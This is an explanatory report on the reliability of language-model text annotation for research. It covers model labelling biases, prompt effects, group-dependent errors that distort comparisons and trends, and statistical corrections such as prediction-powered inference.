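Human coders can all miss the same sentence in a long text and so agree on the wrong label. To check, the researcher can ask the model to quote the passage that led to each flag, then have someone review a sample of these passages from long texts. If many of the flags are right, the reference labels need correcting.

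Where the false positives are real, splitting long texts into passages will not necessarily remove them. If one "yes" passage makes the whole text a "yes", a 1% false positive rate per passage becomes a 39% rate for a text of fifty passages. Checking each flagged passage a second time would help more, as long as the second check does not repeat the first one's mistake. If it wrongly confirmed one false match in five, independently of the first check, the false positive rate would fall from 1% to 0.2% per passage and from 39% to about 10% for the whole text.

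## Which errors come from the model and the prompt?

An error probably comes from the model when people agree about the texts but the model disagrees with them, mostly in the same direction. Models from 2026 still show such biases, but the direction varies with the model, the category and the question. Researchers can partly influence these biases through their choice of model and the instructions they write.

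### Recognising a model's own errors

In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), people and six models checked documents for defects such as false facts and broken logic. The models' prompt contained definitions, examples and boundary rules copied from the human codebook. People agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.92, while the best model agreed with them at 0.57. People found broken logic in 60% of the documents, but no model found it in more than 55%. They found misuse of a real programming interface in 40%, but no model found it in more than 29%. Ambiguity cannot explain much of this, because people rarely disagreed when they applied the same rules. Three models came close to the human total of 68% defective documents, but they flagged different documents.

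It is easier to judge whether a model flags too much or too little from error rates than from counts, because false positives tend to outnumber misses when most comments are harmless. In the study of German TikTok comments by Hakimi and colleagues, an expert relabelled 120 comments for hostility to immigrants without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of them and with Qwen3.5 122B, an open model from 2026, on 76%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen, the model had flagged a comment that the expert had not. The rates also show that Qwen flagged too much, since it flagged 31% of the comments that the expert considered not hostile and missed 8% of those that the expert considered hostile.

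Human annotators can also be strict or lenient. Of the six crowd workers, the strictest labelled 37% of comments hostile and the most lenient about 17%. But a panel mixes strict and lenient people, while a single model applies the same bias to the whole collection.

### Over-flagging and under-flagging

Models can lean in opposite directions on the same texts. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three open 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr (2023), Mistral v0.3 (2024) and Qwen2.5 (2024), on six tweet-labelling tasks, two of which had a harmful label.

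| | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets called hateful | Offensive tweets missed | Other tweets called offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 32% | 24% | 73% | 3% |
| Mistral | 5% | 60% | 31% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7% | 53% | 26% | 18% |

All three models labeled the same tweets and were compared with the same reference labels, so the tweets and labels can't explain why Zephyr missed so much offensive language while Mistral called most harmless tweets hateful. Kotte calls Zephyr lenient and says Mistral and Qwen2.5 overcorrect. That description fits hate speech better than offensive language, because the share of offensive tweets that Mistral and Qwen2.5 missed was larger than the share of other tweets they wrongly flagged as offensive. A model's tendency to over-flag or under-flag one category may therefore not carry over to a similar one.

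On tweets about abortion, all three models leaned towards the neutral label. By the reference labels, 67.5% of the 280 tweets opposed abortion, but the models put the share between 28% and 44%. Kotte suspects that training taught the models to prefer socially acceptable answers. This is plausible, but the models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to test it. Kotte also did not examine individual tweets, and failing to detect implied positions would produce the same result.

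Larger models from the same period also differed, with some marking more errors than people did and others fewer. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) compared the errors that people and models marked in 496 short hotel summaries. Two groups of crowd workers marked 320 and 315 errors, while GPT-4o (2024) marked 556 and Gemma 3 (2025) marked 178. OpenAI's o3-mini (2025) marked very few, but those were accurate. The models marked more errors when the prompt told them to be more lenient and showed them a correct summary. The human reference is weak, however. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and slightly over half of the human marks that experts reviewed were on text with no error. Because people also marked too many errors, the comparison probably understates GPT-4o's excess and overstates o3-mini's shortfall.

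More recent studies mostly find over-flagging. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a model labelled 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. All seven models in *"You" Is Not Toxic* over-flagged comments that address someone as "you". Two studies are exceptions. The models in *Anti-AI in the Wild* under-flagged, and in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), only 7 of 200 conversations that a model had labelled toxic were not toxic. Labelling conversations rather than single comments may have helped, since the study found that another detector often flagged isolated expressions of frustration.

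### Associations with topics and groups

Offensive words make a model more likely to label a harmless comment toxic, but many false positives contain none. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 30,000 news comments that people had not considered toxic. It flagged 49% of those with an offensive term and 6% of the rest. Because offensive terms were rare, comments without any still made up 70% of the false positives.

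To look for other triggers, the researchers had three older models imagine who had written a comment and in what situation. Politics, debate and conspiracy theories featured more strongly in the imagined scene when a model had wrongly called a comment toxic than when it had labelled the comment correctly. Race and gender were much more weakly linked to these errors. The scenes are poor evidence of what caused the labels. For example, GPT-4 Turbo imagined a heated online debate for "Silence would suit you better", but the comment's rudeness could explain both the scene and the label.

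In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested the cause directly by putting an introduction, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:", before each of 5,000 harmless comments. The table gives the share of comments that each model then labeled toxic.

| Introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "someone" discussing "something" | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.6% |
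| A Democrat discussing politics | 0.6% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| A Republican discussing politics | 0.8% | 2.1% | 6.6% |

The comments did not change, so the introductions caused the differences, but the effect was small. For GPT-4 Turbo, "Republican" added eight false positives in 5,000 comments. The cutoff had a much larger effect in the GPT-4o experiment. When the researchers asked for a toxicity rating from 1 to 5 and counted 4 and above as toxic, GPT-4o flagged 1.7% of the 30,000 harmless comments. Counting 3 and above raised this to 18%.

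Newer models also over-flag some topics. On the TikTok comments about border control, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 flagged 45 to 63 percentage points more than the crowd did, whichever prompt or setting the researchers used. But pairs of crowd workers agreed on only 61% of these comments, and the codebook listed demands for stricter borders as a sign of hostility. The models may have applied that criterion more literally than people did. The comments the study calls "rejection rhetoric" give a clearer test, since crowd workers agreed on 92% of them. When given the crowd's two questions, GPT-5.2 flagged the same share as the crowd and Qwen3.5 flagged 36 points more, though there were only 22 of these comments.

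### Definitions, examples and the choice of model

Two controlled studies from 2026 both found that the model matters a great deal and prompt style matters little. Their results conflict on whether examples help.

In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) gave four models different amounts of three codebooks from economics experiments. One codebook separates promises from empty talk, and the other two rate strategic thinking, or how many steps ahead a player reasons about the other players. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had the following accuracy.

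| Prompt | Promises | Strategy in a voting game | Strategy in coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line description | 73% | 47% | 50% |
| One-line description and examples | 90% | 85% | 70% |
| Full codebook text, no examples | 74% | 81% | 81% |
| Full codebook text and examples | 88% | 84% | 82% |

Longer definitions barely improved the labeling of promises, but 21 examples added 14 to 17 points. A model already has the ordinary concept of a promise, so the examples probably helped by showing what these coders counted as one. Strategic thinking is a technical concept, and including the full text in the prompt added more than 30 points. Examples added little after that.

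Bullet points, headings, expert personas and paraphrases had no consistent effect on GPT-5.4 when it had the full text. It did about as well with the raw codebook, which still contained the coders' payment instructions. Smaller models were more sensitive, and GPT-5.4 nano reached only 71% to 78% accuracy with the full text and examples. Çelebi and Penczynski measured accuracy only on messages that both human coders had labelled the same way. The gains therefore show that the model made fewer errors of its own, and the effect on contested messages is unknown.

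*Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) found less consistent effects with six open models released in 2024 and 2025, with 20 to 72 billion parameters. On four political tasks, average F1 scores differed by more than 0.15 between models, and a different model did best on each task. Size did not reliably predict performance, since the smallest model, GPT OSS 20B, tied for the best average. Adding examples to the prompt raised DeepSeek R1's average F1 by 0.05 but lowered GPT OSS's by 0.04 and Qwen 3's by 0.03.

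Findings on examples may conflict partly because the prompts differed before examples were added. McLaren and colleagues added examples to prompts that already contained definitions, and in that situation GPT-5.4 also gained little on strategic thinking. This does not explain why examples made two models worse. The models ran in compressed form at temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0, so some of the smaller differences could be random. A researcher can find out whether examples help with her own task by having the model label a human-coded sample with and without them.

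Instructions to reason step by step had even less predictable effects. They raised Llama 3.1's F1 from 0.57 to 0.64 on speeches about climate change and lowered DeepSeek R1's from 0.71 to 0.47 on economic news. With a one-line prompt, GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning raised its score by 9.5 points on promises and lowered it by 11.5 on the voting game. With the full codebook text, built-in reasoning made no significant difference. Giving Llama 3.1 the persona of an expert political scientist cut its F1 on the climate speeches from 0.57 to 0.23.

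Splitting a judgement into separate questions looks more promising. Hakimi and colleagues first asked GPT-5.2 whether a comment was anti-immigrant. They then asked whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, separately, whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. The share of flagged comments fell from 30% to 22%, and the share of flags that the crowd confirmed rose from 49% to 61%. The single question also used a broader definition that counted opposition to immigration policy, so the split may not explain the whole change.

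### Label names and label order

Changing the labels themselves affects both people and models. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested both on the same versions of the instructions. Ten people labelled each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. Five open models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered 100 times per text and version. People's answers shifted most clearly when the researchers changed the number of points on an offensiveness scale or replaced the names of emotions with synonyms. These changes were also among those that shifted the models' answers most.

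Models reacted more than people to misspelled labels and reversed label order. Li and colleagues measured how far answers moved from those given under the original instructions, with 0 meaning no change. Reversing the offensiveness scale moved Mixtral's answers by 0.48, while adding "or" before the last label moved them by 0.10. People's answers differed by about 0.3 whatever the change. With only ten answers per text, two groups of people given identical instructions would also differ considerably by chance, which can hide small effects. Separate significance tests showed that reversing the scale did change people's offensiveness ratings, and that one misspelling changed their emotion labels.

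It is unclear how far this applies to current models. Çelebi and Penczynski kept the list of labels fixed in every prompt, so the finding that GPT-5.4 is insensitive to formatting and wording does not cover label names or order. Running a sample with the labels in both orders is an easy way to check for order effects.

### What repeated runs show

Even at temperature 0, a model can label the same text differently on different runs. Rounding differences in the hardware can change the result when two answers are almost equally likely. Çelebi and Penczynski cite earlier studies in which 2% to 12% of labels changed between runs, depending on the model and the task. A difference of a few points between two prompts may therefore be noise.

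A model can give a text the same wrong label on every run. Kotte ran all the models at temperature 0, so in a second run Mistral would probably call nearly all the same harmless tweets hateful. Taking the most common label from several runs does not remove such errors. Like a vote among people, it improves accuracy on texts that the model usually labels correctly but reduces it on texts that the model usually gets wrong. If a model labels a text correctly in only 20% of runs, the majority of five runs is correct 6% of the time. Only a comparison with human labels can therefore reveal a consistent bias toward one label.

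The same applies to agreement between successive versions of a model. On the promise task, neighbouring GPT generations (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) had an alpha of 0.89 to 0.91 with each other, compared with 0.48 for the two human coders. Çelebi and Penczynski take this as a sign that results will largely hold when a company retires a model. The comparison favours the models because they appear to have labelled only the messages on which the coders agreed, while the coders' figure includes their disagreements. With two labels, an alpha of about 0.9 means that two models differ on at most about 5% of the messages. GPT-5.4 mislabelled 12% of them, so GPT-4.1 probably made more than half of the same mistakes.

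## Can labels that agree well with people still give wrong research results?

Labels that agree well with people can still give wrong research results if the model makes more errors on some texts than on others and a researcher compares those texts. Suppose 10% of the comments in each of two forums are toxic by majority label. A model finds 80% of the toxic comments in each forum, but it also flags 5% of the harmless comments in forum A and 15% of those in forum B. By the model's labels, 12.5% of the comments in forum A are toxic (8 + 4.5) and 21.5% in forum B (8 + 13.5). A researcher comparing the forums would report a nine-point gap, even though both have the same rate of toxic comments by majority label.

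The problem is not visible in the kappa for both forums combined, which is 0.53 because the false-positive rate averages 10%. A model that flagged 10% of the harmless comments in each forum would have the same kappa, but it would label 17% of comments in each forum as toxic, so there would be no gap. Separate kappas, 0.68 for forum A and 0.43 for forum B, would at least suggest a problem.

### When errors shrink a difference and when they create one

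Errors that occur at the same rates in both groups only shrink a difference. If 10% of the comments in one forum and 20% in the other are toxic, a model with a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 in both will put the shares at 17% and 24%. The gap is then seven points instead of ten. More generally,

reported gap = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × gap by majority label + gap due to unequal error rates

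In the example with no real difference, the last term accounts for all nine points, because 90% of the comments are harmless and the false-positive rates differ by ten points.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that the bias in a comparison depends on the difference in signed error between the groups, not on overall accuracy. In the example, the model overstates toxicity by 2.5 points in forum A and by 11.5 in forum B. Epidemiologists worked out the same problem decades ago for medical tests that are more accurate in one group of patients than in another. Fang and colleagues also warn that annotation errors can bias estimates even when accuracy and agreement are high, for example if a model does worse on certain styles of language.

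Real models have error rates that differ by group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate-speech detection, and filled each one with the names of seven groups. Two models missed hateful statements about women 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than identical statements about the other groups. A study that used either model to compare hatred of women with hatred of religious groups would understate hatred of women.

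A less accurate annotator can give a better estimate than a more accurate one. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0. Three artificial annotators then labelled whether each record mentioned the side effect.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85% | 0.62 |
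| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in others | 94% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in others | 94% | 1.43 |

The random annotator came closest, though only narrowly in comparison with the last one.

Yang and Wang also repeated two published studies with labels from eight models. The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young pupils, in which human graders' scores had given an effect of 0.44 on social studies essays. Every model's scores also showed a positive effect, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. Agreement with the graders did not predict which estimate would be closest. GPT OSS 120B's scores had the highest correlation with the graders' scores (0.73), but Gemma 3 27B's scores gave the closest estimate, 0.35, with a correlation of 0.65.

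The second study found that Russian state television was more likely to mention Russian officials in good economic news than in bad. Labels from some models reproduced this result, while labels from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B reversed it. This is a weaker example of good labels leading to a bad result, because the annotators disagreed on 29% to 66% of the news items, and comparing the labels with the original ones would have given researchers reason to doubt them.

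### Does toxicity rise deeper in a thread?

*"You" Is Not Toxic*, by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, traces a false result to a single tendency of the models. Earlier research had found that toxic conversations have deeper reply trees. Most such research relied on Perspective, a Google classifier that shuts down at the end of 2026. Yue and Vance wanted to know whether language models would give the same answers as people.

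The data were 1.25 million comments from news sites, arranged in about 271,000 reply threads. Crowd workers, most often four per comment, had rated each comment without seeing the comment it replied to. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, and 7.6% of comments met that threshold. Claude Haiku 5.5, given the raters' question and definitions, flagged 22% as toxic.

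Haiku's false-positive rate rose from 12% for comments without second-person words, such as "you" and "your", to 51% for comments with four or more. A single crowd worker's rate, measured against the majority of the other workers, rose only from 6% to 10%. The pattern held among comments of similar length, so length does not explain it.

People use "you" more when they reply to someone. In this dataset, 23% of non-toxic comments that opened a thread contained a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Haiku therefore made more false positives deeper in the thread. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points according to the crowd's. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, the difference between the two trends disappeared.

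They also prove that the formula for the two forums holds for trends like this one:

reported trend = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × crowd's trend + part due to uneven false positives + part due to uneven true positives

In a 5% sample of the articles, Haiku flagged about 65% of the toxic comments and 19% of the non-toxic ones. If these rates had been the same at every depth, its labels would have shown toxicity falling by about 0.06 points per level, half the fall in the crowd's labels. Constant error rates can flatten a trend but cannot reverse it, as long as the model flags toxic comments more often than non-toxic ones. Variation in the false positive rate across depths accounted for 90% of the difference between Haiku's trend and the crowd's.

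### Replacing "you" with "they"

Comments that say "you" may differ from others in many ways, such as containing more disagreement. To test whether the word itself mattered, Yue and Vance changed "you" to "they" or "them" throughout the 5% sample (60,668 comments). For example, Haiku labeled "You're lecturing a fence post" as toxic, but not "They're lecturing a fence post".

The change removed 67% of the false rise for Haiku and 73% for the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the researchers compared only comments within the same thread, it removed all of Haiku's false rise. The reverse edit, changing "they" to "you" in clearly harmless replies at least two levels down, raised the share that Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

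No person judged the edited comments, so it remains possible that being told "you're lecturing a fence post" really is ruder than hearing it about someone else. Crowd workers who see a comment in isolation may underrate that difference. Some evidence supports this, since the share of non-toxic comments that the sites' moderators had rejected rose with depth, by 0.25 points per level.

However, that is only a quarter of the rise in Haiku's false positives. The over-flagging was just as strong among comments in which no rater had found anything wrong, even a mild insult. Haiku flagged 8% of these when they had no second-person word and 43% when they had four or more. Its errors also include the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article", which is hard to read as rude.

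### Parent comments, prompts and other models

Showing the models the parent comment did not reduce the false rise among replies, though it might have helped them recognise "you" as an ordinary part of replying. The rise grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level for Haiku and stayed about the same for Sonnet. The pronoun also explained less of the rise when the models saw the parent. In exchanges where the reply or its parent addressed someone, rewriting both comments removed only 25% of Haiku's false rise and 48% of Sonnet's.

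The crowd's lack of context does not explain the difference either. Other raters, who could see the parent comment, had labelled 9,903 of the replies. Toxicity again fell slightly with depth in their labels, but it rose by 1.92 points per level in Haiku's, which were also made with the parent comment visible.

Most attempts to improve the prompt made the false rise larger. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic added 0.26 points to the rise, and letting it reason at length added 0.83. Giving it eight labelled examples raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but added 0.29 points to the rise. A researcher who chose the prompt with the best agreement would therefore have distorted the trend more.

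The same was true of the choice of model. Yue and Vance compared seven models on the 5% sample, setting each model's cutoff so that the model flagged about as many comments as the crowd did. The crowd's trend in this sample was −0.16 points per level, and the table shows how far each model's trend lay above that.

| Model | Kappa with the crowd | Excess trend, points per level | Excess at a fixed number of second-person words |
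|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.33 | +0.49 | +0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.31 | +0.39 | +0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | +0.26 | −0.07 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.30 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.26 | −0.07 | −0.30 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.24 | +0.23 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21 | +0.19 | −0.01 |

The two models that agreed best with the crowd distorted the trend most. The matched cutoff reduced the Claude models' false rise but did not remove it. All seven models flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as harmless comments with none, although this did not produce a false rise in Gemma's labels. The five open models are small and fairly old, and the only commercial models in the study were Claude models, so it is unclear whether current models from OpenAI or Google show the same pattern.

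This bias distorted results less on other sites. With questions that matched each site's human labels, Haiku flagged harmless comments containing "you" 3 to 8 points more often than other harmless comments on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages, compared with 17 points on the news comments. In one Reddit collection, hate speech fell by 2.5 points per level according to the human labels and by 1.2 according to Haiku's, so Haiku's labels showed the right direction but only about half the decline.

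### What a given kappa leaves open

Kappa is a poor guide to whether the model's labels will compare the two forums correctly. Across their 2,000 comments, the model makes 180 false alarms and misses 40 toxic comments. Kappa depends only on these totals and the number of toxic comments. If all the misses were in forum A and all the false alarms in forum B, the model's labels would put toxicity at 6% in A and 28% in B. If the errors were the other way around, forum A would have the higher rate by the same 22 points. Kappa would be 0.53 in both cases.

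Yue and Vance prove an equivalent result for trends. With the totals fixed, the most extreme trends arise when the errors are at the very top or bottom of the threads, and nearly every value in between is possible. On the news comments, a model that flags as many comments as the crowd and has a kappa of 0.9 could produce trends from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level. With a kappa of 0.5, the range is −3.02 to +7.12.

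These are worst cases, and real errors seldom follow such a pattern. Across language models and specialised classifiers, higher kappa tended to go with less distortion of the depth trend in six of the study's seven collections of comments. No annotator with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed the direction of a result or found a significant trend where the human labels showed none. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, had a kappa of 0.91 on Wikipedia discussions and understated a rise of 7.27 points per level by 0.54 points, an error few researchers would worry about.

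Haiku's kappa on the news comments was only 0.25, well below the 0.43 of a single crowd worker, so it did not agree well with people, and a routine check would have raised doubts about it. The proof shows that high agreement cannot guarantee a correct trend. The data suggest that high agreement is still decent protection against getting the trend wrong when the trend is strong, but less so when it is as slight as the crowd's 0.12-point fall.

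Low agreement led to wrong answers in practice. Yue and Vance drew repeated samples of 10,000 to 100,000 news comments and tested whether toxicity in each sample rose significantly, fell significantly or did neither. Haiku's labels gave a different answer from the crowd's in 70% to 100% of the samples, compared with 15% to 37% for a single crowd worker's labels.

### A test of 2,361 hypotheses

*"You" Is Not Toxic* examines a few results in depth, while *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a model's labels lead to a wrong conclusion across social science. The researchers collected 37 tasks, such as labelling stance, hate speech, politeness and political ideology, from 21 published datasets. They had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

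Each of the 2,361 hypotheses concerned a difference between two groups of texts. One might ask, for example, whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain a larger share of right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. About half of the hypotheses used such background information, and the rest split the texts by a keyword. The researchers tested each hypothesis with logistic regression, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels, and treated the result from the human labels as correct. They distinguish four kinds of wrong conclusion:

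- **Type I:** the model's labels show a significant difference and the human labels do not.
- **Type II:** the human labels show a significant difference and the model's labels do not.
- **Type S (sign):** both show a significant difference, but in opposite directions.
- **Type M (magnitude):** both show a significant difference in the same direction, but of a different size.

The overall risk is the average of the Type I error rate where the human labels showed no difference and the combined Type II and Type S error rate where they showed one. It excludes Type M errors.

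| Labels from | Type I | Type II | Type S | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The strongest models led to a wrong conclusion in roughly 31% of cases. The smallest did so in half, which is hardly better than random labels. The larger models did better because they missed and reversed fewer differences, but they produced about as many false differences as the smallest Llama. Using a better model of this generation therefore did little to prevent researchers from reporting an effect that the human labels did not support.

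Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% on average.

Accuracy only weakly predicted whether the conclusions were correct. In one task on pupils' essays, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 0.93 and still gave the wrong conclusion half of the time. Baumann and colleagues also tried to predict errors from the task, the model, the prompt, the F1 score and the statistical result. Together these explained 15% of the variation in errors. The F1 score accounted for about a thirteenth of that 15%, and the prompt's style for almost none of it.

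A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of those with a difference, at least one combination reversed it. Each task had some 90 or more combinations, many of them using weak models, so a few odd results are unsurprising. But even with only the seven best models, the researchers could produce a false difference for 70% of the hypotheses that had none. A reader who sees only the chosen combination cannot detect this.

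### Results near the significance threshold

The risk was highest when the p-value was close to 0.05, the usual limit for calling a result significant. Suppose human annotators label 100 of 1,000 comments as toxic in one forum and 128 of 1,000 in another. The p-value is 0.049, so the difference is significant. If one of the 128 toxic labels changes to non-toxic, the p-value becomes 0.057 and the difference is no longer significant.

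Even errors that are equally common in both forums can have this effect. A model with a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 would flag about 170 comments in the first forum and 190 in the second, and the p-value would rise to about 0.25. If 200 comments in the second forum were toxic instead, the same model would flag 170 and 240, and the p-value would be about 0.0001. The errors shrink the difference between the forums in both cases, but the larger difference remains statistically significant.

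Among hypotheses for which the human labels fell just short of significance, the Type I error rate approached 70%. This figure overstates the problem, because a result just short of significance is itself uncertain, and a new sample with perfect labels could easily fall on the other side. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their reference results are estimates, and they report that the overall risk remained largely stable when they accounted for this uncertainty. Errors also occurred well away from the threshold, where a few changed labels cannot explain them. They probably arose because labeling error rates differed between the groups.

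### Why human agreement did not predict the risk

Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well people agreed on a task and how often the models' labels led to a wrong conclusion. One reason is that agreement measures how consistently people label single texts. The conclusion also depends on the size of the difference between groups, the number of texts and whether the model's errors favour one group, which agreement between people doesn't measure.

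The study also could not easily have found a correlation, because human agreement hardly varied between its tasks. The researchers generally removed texts that people had labelled differently, so that they could treat the remaining labels as correct. As a result, 17 of the 22 tasks with a known alpha had a value of exactly 1. The results show that a task is not automatically safe to give to a model because people agree on it, but they do not show that agreement is irrelevant.

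Removing those texts also affects the 31%. It gave the models an easier collection than a researcher would normally have, which should have lowered the risk. However, any mistakes left in the human labels counted against the models. More than a third of the tasks had only one reference label per text, so disagreement could not be detected there. Some of these labels, such as a politician's party, are a matter of record, but others are one person's interpretation.

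The models in this study are also old. The strongest commercial one was GPT-4o, and the newest open ones date from 2025. Replies were limited to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left almost no room for reasoning. Current models would probably miss fewer differences, but the problem may remain. The study's false-difference rate was barely lower for larger models, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, both from 2026, made errors that followed the structure of the conversation.

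### If a text has no single true label

In both studies, a result counts as wrong if it differs from the one obtained with human labels. Nakamura and colleagues dispute that standard in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They argue that if a text and its codebook allow two readings, the text has no true label for the model to miss, and the true share of toxic comments is also undefined.

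Some results depend on which human labels are used as the standard. Yue and Vance also measured how much more likely a reply is to be toxic when the comment it answers is toxic. The ratio was 2.39 with the crowd's majority labels and 1.63 with only one rater per comment. In the 5% sample, it rose from 1.96 to 3.72 as the researchers required a larger share of "toxic" votes. Haiku's labels gave a ratio of 1.80, which is within the range from human labels, so it is hard to say that Haiku's result is wrong.

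The depth trend, by contrast, fell at every cutoff for "toxic" that the researchers tried, from 30% to 80% of votes, so none of those standards would have produced Haiku's rise. Strict and lenient readings of toxicity are both reasonable, but a comparison needs the same one for both groups. If a researcher applies the strict reading to replies and the lenient one to opening comments, the difference she measures reflects her own inconsistency.

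Nakamura and colleagues offer a way to calculate how much ambiguity could matter. The researcher decides which texts are ambiguous, then counts all of them as harmless to get the lowest possible share of toxic comments and all of them as toxic to get the highest:

lowest share = clear toxic texts / all texts

highest share = (clear toxic texts + ambiguous texts) / all texts

Suppose that in each of the two forums 8% of the comments are clearly toxic and 6% are ambiguous. The toxic share in each forum is then between 8% and 14%, so the gap between them can be at most six points in either direction. Ambiguity therefore cannot account for the model's nine-point gap. If 10% of the comments in each forum had been ambiguous, a nine-point gap would have been possible, but only if nearly all the ambiguous comments were toxic in one forum and harmless in the other.

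The calculation assumes that the labels of the clear texts are correct, and it gives wide ranges when many texts are ambiguous. Still, it shows uncertainty that a codebook rule such as "if in doubt, choose not toxic" hides. Nakamura and colleagues point out that forcing unclear texts into one category can raise agreement while making the labels less valid. If one forum has more veiled insults than the other, such a rule will make that forum look more civil than it is, even though every coder and model that follows the rule will agree on the labels.

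## How can a small set of human labels correct a large set made by a model?

If people label a random sample of the texts that a model has labelled, a researcher can measure how far the model's errors shift a result and then remove that shift. This works even when the model makes more errors in one group of texts than in another. But the precision of the corrected result depends mostly on the number of human labels, and labels from a weak model improve it little.

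### The basic correction

Suppose a model has flagged 17% of a very large collection of comments as toxic. The researcher draws 500 comments at random, and people call 50 of them toxic, or 10%. The model flagged 40 of those 50 (a true-positive rate of 0.8) and 45 of the other 450 (a false-positive rate of 0.1), which makes 85 comments, or 17% of the sample. On average, the human label is 7 points below the model's, so

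corrected share = model's share in all texts + average human-minus-model difference in the sample = 17% − 7% = 10%

On average, the corrected share matches what the human annotators would have found if they had labelled the whole collection. This is true however bad the model is, because the sample they labelled measures the model's errors directly. If the annotators take sarcasm literally, the corrected share will include that mistake.

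The human labels alone also give 10%, so the model is only useful if it makes the estimate more precise. Here it makes the estimate less precise. The human-minus-model difference is +1 for the 10 toxic comments that the model missed, −1 for the 45 false alarms and 0 for the rest. These differences have a variance of 0.105, so the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is √(0.105 / 500), or 1.45 percentage points. A general formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same figure. For the human labels alone, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or 1.34 points, so the researcher would have done better to use only those labels.

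### Prediction-powered inference

The basic correction does badly here because it gives the model's flags too much weight. Suppose the model flagged 19% of the sample but only 17% of the whole collection. The sample would then probably contain too many toxic comments, so the researcher should lower the human share. The basic correction lowers it by the full 2 points. But only 47% of flagged comments are toxic, compared with 2% of the others, so each extra flagged comment adds only about 0.45 toxic comments to the sample. Lowering the share by 0.9 points would be enough.

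The remedy is to multiply the model's labels by a weight:

estimate = weight × model's share in all texts + average of (human label − weight × model label) in the sample

A weight of 1 gives the basic correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. In the example, a weight of 0.45 lowers the standard error to 1.11 points. Reaching that precision without the model would take about 730 human labels, so the model's labels add as much precision as about 230 more human labels.

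Statisticians call these methods prediction-powered inference. *PPI++* (2023) added a weight on the model's labels because the original version could be less precise than human labels alone. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from human labels alone, but the researcher has to estimate that weight from the data, which is harder with few human labels.

The best weight, as *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) points out, is closely related to the correlation between human and model labels. The gain in precision depends on the same correlation. If r is the correlation and the collection is very large, n human labels are worth

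n / (1 − r²)

labels. In the example r is 0.56, so 500 labels are worth about 730. With a correlation of 0.9, they would be worth about 2,600. Prevalence matters here too. If half of the comments were toxic, a model with the same error rates would have a correlation of 0.70 with people, and 500 labels would be worth about 990.

### Why a single pair of error rates is not enough

There is an older correction that uses the model's error rates. For a single share it works well:

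corrected share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) = (17% − 10%) / 0.7 = 10%

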